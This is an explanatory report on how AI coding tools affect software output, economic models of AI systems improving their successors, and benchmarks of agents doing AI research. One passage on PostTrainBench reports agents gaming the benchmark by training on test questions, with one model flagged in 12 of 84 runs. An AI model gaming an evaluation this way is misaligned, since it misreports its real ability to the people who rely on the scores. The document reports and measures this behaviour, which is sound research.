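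The estimate for releases is less certain. Most developers had published none before adopting AI, so the calculation excludes them. Releases also rose 29 per cent among users of Claude Code, but only about 1 per cent or less among users of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. This difference may reflect the greater skill of Claude Code's users rather than the tool itself.

The increase in useful software probably lies somewhere between the 17.3× increase in code and the 1.3× increase in releases, but these counts alone can't show where. AI often writes longer code than a person would, which inflates the code figure. A release counts once whether it contains one new feature or 20, so the release figure could understate the gain. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't mean that developers wasted nearly all the extra code.

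### Where output is lost between code and product

Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, and people put the same effort as before into the next. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of

*G* = [θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

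Here θ is the importance of the earlier stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best fit the autocomplete results. An elasticity that low means extra code is a poor substitute for the work of checking it and fitting it together.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applying the formula once predicts 1.5 times as many files, and applying it at every later stage predicts 9 per cent more releases, close to the measured 10 per cent. Making *A* infinite, as if writing code took no effort, predicts 1.6 times as many files and still only about 9 per cent more releases.

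That limit comes from a simple model with two parameters fitted to five results. The model also holds human effort at each stage fixed, although developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Interactive agents have already exceeded the limit, raising releases by 20 per cent, about twice as much as unlimited code would in the model. Demirer and colleagues explain that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The researchers expect AI to ease more of the bottlenecks as it improves, according to MIT Sloan.

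Review is the bottleneck with the clearest evidence. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
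| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Part of the company's gain in speed therefore came from less human checking, which could have lowered quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a reversal happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change, so the reversal rate can miss security holes and code that has become harder to maintain. A high merge rate is also weaker evidence of quality when reviewers look less closely.

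AI developers' own public projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. By the end of the study period, at least 17 per cent of pull requests involved AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the typical rate for those with AI was about eight percentage points lower. The difference disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors cause it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use.

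Demirer and colleagues found that new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. New releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

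Total use of the new apps did not rise with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. For Apple, they counted ratings instead, because Apple doesn't publish downloads. The totals were flat on the two phone stores and kept falling on Chrome, where they were already in decline. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

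Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good apps may be going unnoticed because people's attention didn't grow with the supply. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also exclude software that companies build for their own use and improvements to apps that already have users, which could account for much of AI's benefit.

### Why the port of Bun was a favourable case

A port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, avoided many of these bottlenecks. Bun's developers reportedly used AI to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. That is fast for a program of its size, and it suggests that AI can now handle some large projects as well as short tasks.

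A port is unusually well suited to AI because the old program defines what the new one must do. The developers didn't have to find out what users wanted, design the features or attract an audience. Existing tests could show whether each translated part behaved like the original, so an agent could keep correcting its work without waiting for a person.

Tests check only what someone thought to include, and a port can pass them all and still be slower, less secure or harder for its maintainers to understand. A single success also can't show how often similar projects fail, or how long the same work would have taken people. Building a new product without an existing specification or tests would be much stronger evidence of automated software development.

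### How quickly the results age

The randomised trial with the clearest result, a 19 per cent slowdown for developers using AI, is also the oldest. METR has since measured time horizons more than ten times as long as those of the models in that trial, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current tools. However, the developers mistakenly believed that they were faster, which is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

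The field studies are newer, but they also don't cover the latest models. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' study adopted their tools by December 2025, and He and colleagues' data end in April 2026, five months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

The age of the data matters most if better models caused the gains, as Demirer and colleagues think. They followed the earliest users of Claude Code, whose gains levelled off over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose tool kept the same underlying model, showed no such rise.

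He and colleagues couldn't confirm this at their company. They tested whether output jumped after three model releases between September 2025 and February 2026, then ran the same test with a made-up release in August 2025. The made-up release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, because output was rising so steadily that almost any date would have appeared to mark a jump. They thought practice was a more likely explanation, since gains grew with each developer's accumulated use of AI, but the models were also improving over the same months.

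If better models are the main cause, the estimates go out of date with each major release. If practice matters more, studies of people who have just started using AI underestimate what those people can do with the same tools after a year. Either way, AI's effect on writing code today is probably larger than the published figures. The effect on finished software depends on how quickly companies can change the way they review and release it, which new models don't automatically speed up.

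## Models of AI systems that improve their successors

AI companies develop the software that trains their next models. If AI speeds up that work, each model helps produce a better one, which can speed up the work further. The statistician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that one could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

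Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute the word "unquestionably" in Good's argument. Each new machine may be a better researcher, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Progress may also depend on something the machine can't supply, such as more chips. Economists have put Good's argument into equations to work out when the process speeds up and when it dies out.

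### Writing code, doing research and replacing the researchers

That AI writes code, that AI does research, and that AI trains a better successor without people are three separate claims, though people often treat them as one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff writing their own code until about 2023, copying short snippets from chatbots until 2025, and then using agents that can write whole files. These changes all concern writing code. Research also involves choosing which ideas deserve scarce computing time, designing experiments to test them, and noticing when a promising result is a fluke. To train a successor without people, AI would have to do all of this and everything else, from preparing the data to deciding whether to stop a failing run.

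Progress would slow down even in a fully automated laboratory if improvements became harder to find faster than its AI researchers improved. It could also speed up in a laboratory that still employs people, if AI did enough of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore focus on self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same.

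The usual name for the process, recursive self-improvement, does not reflect these differences. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) describes several uses of the term. Some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, which began long ago. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for a process that runs without people.

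### When the feedback loop speeds up

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it says:

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *L*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. *L* is research labour, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent unless more researchers join.

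For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, added research labour has to exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as labour. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. As long as people do the research, steady progress requires hiring more and more of them, as it did in the chip industry.

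If AI instead does all the research, and the number of AI researchers a company can run on its chips rises in proportion to *S*, then the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ−β). If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds more than enough labour to achieve the next doubling as quickly, so growth speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows.

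With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^0.1, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take seven and a half years instead of ten. Under this formula, efficiency becomes infinite after about 15 years. Real software must reach some limit before then, so the formula can describe only part of the process.

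The feedback is weaker while people still do much of the work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) calculate total labour by adding the number of human researchers to the number of AI copies. If AI supplies half the labour, doubling its efficiency raises the total by only 50 per cent. With the same λ and β and a fixed human staff, growth would speed up only after AI supplied five-sixths of the labour.

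### Whether more labour can replace experiments

The calculation so far leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they have trained models with and without it, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

A simple way to include experiments is to give labour and compute equal weight, so that research effort is *L*^½ × *E*^½, where *E* is experiment compute. If *E* is fixed, doubling the labour increases research effort by only 41 per cent. With the same λ and β, the growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(−0.2), so growth slows as *S* rises.

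| Who or what does the research, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 | Effective *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour alone | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |
| AI labour with half the weight, experiment compute fixed | 0.6 | 15% longer | 20 years |

The half-and-half formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 1. More labour then always increases research effort, although each further increase of the same size takes more labour than the last. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and with fixed compute, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. If the two start with equal weight, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

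| σ | Greatest possible gain from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.9 | 512× |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* with a value equivalent to a σ of 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold, enough to fit a decade of research into four months, at least until ideas became much harder to find. At a σ of 0.5, they would only double the pace. Davidson also quotes Epoch AI's remark that nobody had a good estimate of this parameter.

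Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. They compared each company's ratio of compute to staff with the relative price of the two. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute very easily.

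They then repeated the calculation with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run as the scarce input. Small experiments may not show what will work in a frontier model, so the experiments have to grow as frontier models do. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra labour useless without extra experiments.

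The estimates conflict because compute became cheaper relative to wages while experiments became more expensive. As the price of a single calculation fell steeply, companies bought much more compute per employee, as they would if compute and labor were easy to substitute for each other. But frontier training runs grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

Neither estimate is reliable. The data are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. For the same company and year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The two figures may define research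 differently. An error in the ratio would not affect the elasticities if the real ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both could be badly off.

The assumption is especially awkward for the second version, which holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. That version also has training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the formula fits the data so closely. In the first version, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, although they describe their robustness checks as giving similar results. The lower estimate is below 1, but too close to it to rule out either answer.

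In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one critic argued that a low σ is hard to reconcile with history. Compute for experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become nearly worthless at some point. Another commenter replied that compute had also become far cheaper relative to labour, so the quantities are weak evidence without a comparison to prices.

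Davidson accepted much of the criticism as it applied to raw compute, but thought it weaker for near-frontier experiments. If a company's total compute and its largest training run both grow 100-fold, it can run no more experiments at 1 per cent of frontier size than before. The number of these experiments may hardly have changed in a decade, so the historical growth in compute doesn't show how well labour can replace them.

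The critic also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would probably make much slower progress than OpenAI. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if staff much faster and better than OpenAI's made hardly any difference. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one. Researchers say they are short of compute now, whereas the slow-thinking staff would not be. The thought experiment makes a ceiling just above today's pace look unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a ceiling of 30×.

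### Amdahl's law and the tasks that remain

Even with plenty of compute, AI may be able to speed up only part of the research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Making 80 per cent of the work ten times faster gives a gain of 3.6×. Making that 80 per cent instantaneous gives at most 5×, because a job that used to take 100 hours still takes 20. To get a gain of 20×, AI would have to make 95 per cent of the work instantaneous.

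The law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers may instead be able to do more of the tasks that AI has made faster, for example by running thousands of automated checks rather than carefully choosing one. Tadepalli derives a more general ceiling, (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of research tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. This σ is different from the elasticity between labour and experiment compute that Whitfill and Wu estimated.

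| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 6× |
| 80% | 5× | 25× | 62× |
| 95% | 20× | 400× | 2,200× |

The last column uses Tadepalli's baseline value, which comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. All the ceilings assume that AI labour is unlimited and that people move to the tasks AI can't do. The difference between the columns shows how much the ceilings depend on a parameter that nobody has measured for AI research.

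The same problem can arise within the software. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to verify, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take long experiments to judge. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, the run still needs half the original amount. Other improvements have limits of their own. If a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Progress could therefore come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts, which look self-sustaining until the easy improvements run out.

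*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot picks the low-hanging apples, but a person still has to climb for the rest. Large early gains from the agent are therefore poor evidence about the long run, because people might have made the same improvements anyway.

Training time adds a delay that more researchers can't remove. Suppose a new model takes three months of research and then three months of training. Even instant research would only double the pace, by cutting the cycle from six months to three. Companies can work on the next model during a training run, but many discoveries made after the run starts have to wait for the following one. Companies could also use efficiency gains to shorten training, but if efficiency doubles, a six-week run would only match the model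 that used to take three months.

The delay is shorter for changes that don't need a new training run. A company that finds a cheaper way to run its current model can put more copies of it to work on research the same day. Better tools and additional reinforcement learning can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. The simple formula, in which every gain in *S* immediately raises *L*, fits these improvements better than it fits a new generation of models.

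Experiments take time too, and some must wait for the results of others. In the discussion of his essay, Davidson doubted that this could block even a tenfold speed-up, because the same reasoning would imply that other sciences reach a point where more research is useless, and he knew of none that had.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the historical growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this for software including chess programs. Chess is convenient because a program's strength is easy to measure. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the growth of research inputs with how fast efficiency doubled in several areas.

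Later estimates build on this work. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used computer vision, meaning software that recognises images. They also modelled the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research and the distance to the limits of software, which the basic formula leaves out. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made estimates for vision and language models. Tadepalli collected the results:

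| Study | Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | not given | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to acceleration, but it depends on measurements of algorithmic efficiency that disagree widely. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise.

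Historical values of *r* may also be too high for a future in which compute stays fixed, because researchers gained staff and chips together in the past. If the chips account for half of the effect, the return to labour alone is half as large. Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models would become 0.95, just below the threshold. This adjustment could therefore determine whether *r* exceeds the threshold, and its size depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't establish.

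Davidson gives another reason to adjust *r* downwards. Each increase in hardware let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had searched before. They may have been finding the easiest improvements at each scale, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scale to search. At that stage his median estimate of *r* was about 3, well above the central figures in the table.

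Even a precise value of *r* wouldn't give the pace of the acceleration, because that depends on the difference between λ and β, and *r* is their ratio. Halving λ to 0.3 and β to 0.25 leaves *r* at 1.2, but each doubling then takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, instead of 7 per cent.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a version of the condition that they could test with current data. They split the loop into three effects: how much research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, how much efficiency improves capability, and how much capability adds to research effort. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of these three effects exceeds 1.

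The first link is the returns to research. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experiment compute all triple every year, so *r* is 1. For the second link they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles. Nobody has measured the third link directly, so they calculated how strong it would have to be. With *r* at 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, so a gain of 4.5 points must double research productivity, which is roughly 15 per cent per point.

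Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with the record since Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. From then until Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best score on the index rose by 16 points. The company's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even if that figure is right and AI gave no speed-up at the start, productivity rose by only about 9 per cent per point. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over the 16 points.

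On these figures, the loop is not yet self-sustaining. But the conclusion is sensitive to the growth of algorithmic efficiency, for which Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5× to 10× a year. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold changes as follows:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | *r* | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.4 | 42% |
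| 2.5× | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10× a year, the 9 per cent figure meets the threshold, and the same evidence would show that the acceleration had begun. The result also depends heavily on the engineers' self-reported productivity gain. If their true gain were 2×, the gain per point would be about 4 per cent, below every threshold in the table. Productivity on engineering tasks should also overstate the effect on research effort, because human labour is only one of the inputs to research.

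Research inputs may now be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. They quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If efficiency doesn't speed up to match, the returns to research are lower than 1. The third link, however, is probably getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the latest models.

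In its note, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for seeing which numbers matter than for drawing conclusions about 2026.

The single capability score also doesn't distinguish between types of task. AI might become very good at tasks that improve AI, such as optimising code against a clear measure, without improving as fast at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then speed up research on algorithms without improving as much at deciding what software to build.

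Fixed training compute could also stop efficiency gains from improving capability. In an extreme example from the paper's appendix, a better algorithm helps only if the company has enough compute for it, so AI researchers would soon accumulate algorithms that no existing cluster could use. This follows from the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that many past gains appeared only at larger scale. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected compute to grow, and would look for different ones if the supply were fixed.

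However, compute is unlikely to stay fixed for long. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data needed to make AI better still. This economic loop can sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone could not. It should be slower than the software loop, because chips, data centres and power supplies take time to build.

### More copies or better researchers

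The standard model measures AI labour by the number of copies, so enough copies of a weak AI system can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would together be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the compute used to run trained models. If AI could already do a coding task, writing better code with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency.

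Neither kind of progress is sufficient alone. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks almost for free, and the tasks left to people set the pace, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. People can concentrate on fewer tasks, but total research output can't grow beyond what the fixed supply of human and AI labour allows. Tadepalli shows that a lasting acceleration requires a separate return above 1 for each:

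efficiency return = *g*ν / *g*R

capability return = *k* × *s* × *g*h / ((1 − σ) × *g*R)

The growth rates in these formulas are logarithmic, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year. Efficiency grows at a rate *g*ν of 0.92, or about 2.5× a year. Research labour grows at a rate *g*R of 0.86, or about 2.4× a year, based on staff numbers at AI companies. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

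Tadepalli bases the capability return on METR's time horizon, whose 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 makes *g*h equal to 1.93. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth (*s*) to software rather than compute. The parameter *k* describes how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths. At its baseline of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. With the task elasticity σ at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

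Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random, 200,000 times, from ranges that reflect the published evidence. The efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56 per cent of the draws and the capability return in 85 per cent. Both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent, and only these draws produce an explosion. He warns that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and on the model being right.

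A firmer result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws. If that is correct, capability already grows fast enough for a software explosion, and the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance matters more. The popular chart of task lengths, which measures capability, would then be the wrong place to look for the limit.

The simulation only partly covers the weaknesses of the capability return. Tadepalli estimated *k* from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose to test AI models, and a real laboratory's work may contain a larger share of very long projects. At the lowest *k* he considers, 0.52, the capability return falls to about 1.4 with the other inputs unchanged. The model also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, although AI models fail at many short tasks and succeed at some long ones.

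The model's most important omission is experiment compute. Tadepalli acknowledges this and presents the work as a theory of AI labour, not of everything research needs. Including a shortage of experiments would make an explosion less likely. The model also never reaches full automation, and it treats AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency. These last two omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

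### The parameters that matter most

In Tadepalli's model, learning how fast efficiency really grows would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold also depends on algorithmic efficiency, but they mean efficiency in training, whereas Tadepalli is mainly concerned with the cost of running models. A company could make rapid progress on one and little on the other.

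Two other parameters could overturn either result. If experiment compute and labour are strong complements, a high *r* produces only a temporary speed-up, and estimates of the elasticity of substitution between them range from about zero to 2.6. The effect of more capable AI on research effort is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues write that they have almost no evidence about it, because studies of AI assistance compare working with AI to working without it, rather than comparing one model to a slightly better one.

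AI companies have much of the missing information. Outsiders have few reliable figures for the training compute of models released since 2024, and none for the share of research budgets that goes to running AI agents. Companies could publish both without revealing how their models work.

The elasticity between labour and compute is harder to estimate, because companies have never varied one while holding the other constant. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would make the experiment cheaper. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would be guesses, but informed ones, because they decide every week whether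 to ask for more researchers or more compute.

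## Tests of AI systems doing AI research

The economic models depend on how much AI research AI can already do. Researchers can test this directly by giving an AI system part of the work of building an AI model and judging the result. Some tests have a fixed goal and an automatic score. In others, the system has to decide for itself what would count as a good answer.

### Speeding up a small training program

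Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster version must pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3×. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52×. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

How much a program can be sped up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. If a program spends 98 per cent of its time on avoidable work, removing that work makes it 50 times faster, but well-tuned code cannot be sped up that much. Anthropic therefore warns against reading 52× as a real-world training speed-up, and puts more weight on how models compare with each other and with a person on the same task.

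The comparison between models is stronger than the comparison with humans, because the human figure covers less than one working day and someone with a week might get well past 4×. Anthropic's essay also doesn't give the time or computing budget for Claude's runs, so readers can't tell whether Claude was cheaper than a researcher.

### Training another model in ten hours

Post-training is a larger part of building a new model. It turns a base model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that answers questions and uses tools. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours to improve a small base model's score on a test. The agent had internet access but no starter code or training data, so it had to find data, choose a method, write the training program and submit a finished model. Four base models and seven tests made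 28 combinations.

The overall score is a weighted average across the tests. Scores for the first three agents in the table come from the March paper by Rank and colleagues. Scores for the other four come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper about a system of the same name. The two papers give similar scores for models tested in both, such as 20.2 and 19.0 for GPT-5.4.

| Who did the post-training | Average score |
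|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer, running the Chinese model GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| The base models' own developers | 51.1% |

The early scores are less impressive than they look. The base models scored 18.1 per cent with a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training. They often fail because they put answers in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily by fixing that, but thought that approaching 50 per cent would take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning. The best agents now score in that higher range.

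Results on the separate tests show where GPT-5.6 Sol still falls short:

| Test | Base models | After post-training by GPT-5.6 Sol | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 94.4% | 85.0% |
| Short programming problems | 12.8% | 64.0% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 30.1% | 36.2% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 27.4% | 43.3% |
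| Creative writing | 1.3% | 26.4% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 7.5% | 29.2% |

Function calling mainly requires a model to produce a command in exactly the right format, and it contributes about 7 of Sol's 36 points. Competition mathematics is just as easy to score, but the agents made little progress on it, probably because a small model must gain new ability as well as learn the right format.

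The comparison with the developers is uneven in both directions. Developers typically spend thousands of chip-hours on post-training, while an agent gets ten. But the agent tunes a model for only one test, and the developers' models have to handle every kind of request. In the March paper, an agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. That is a real success, but at a narrower goal than Google's, because Google's version also has to do other tasks.

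Agents also tend to stick with the first method they try. Every agent in the March study relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and then adjusted the data and settings. *TrainExplorer* tries to correct this by giving its agents a library of more than 300 research papers and making them change one component at a time, so they can tell which change helped. These agents switched strategy 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for Claude Code, and scored 7.3 points higher than Claude Code when both ran the GLM-5.2 model. People designed the procedure, so part of the gain comes from their knowledge of how to run experiments.

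*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several other systems have raised scores on PostTrainBench by adding similar structure. RSI-Dojo itself generates large numbers of post-training tasks, which researchers can use to train the skill into a model. Training on these tasks could make agents better at post-training, but their PostTrainBench scores would then be a poorer guide to how well they do research they haven't practised.

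Some agents broke the rules, for example by training on the test questions. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for violations and gave each run it flagged the base model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in their study, also had the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. The checker can miss violations, so some scores may still be too high.

Companies already use agents for AI research. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution.

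### What a dollar buys from an agent and from a person

METR (2026) proposed a measure of whether an agent is worth its cost, which a test score doesn't show. The measure, called the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would make the same amount of progress on a problem. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The measure builds partly on Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, in which agents run out of improvements sooner than people do.

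METR tested AI systems on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of the human work, METR asked two of the most active contributors how long six of their records had taken. The total was about 142 hours for a combined 9.8 per cent gain in training speed, or roughly 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind all the records and corrected for its underestimates, which gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, a 1 per cent gain costs about $2,500. Before 2025, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, the same gain cost about $200.

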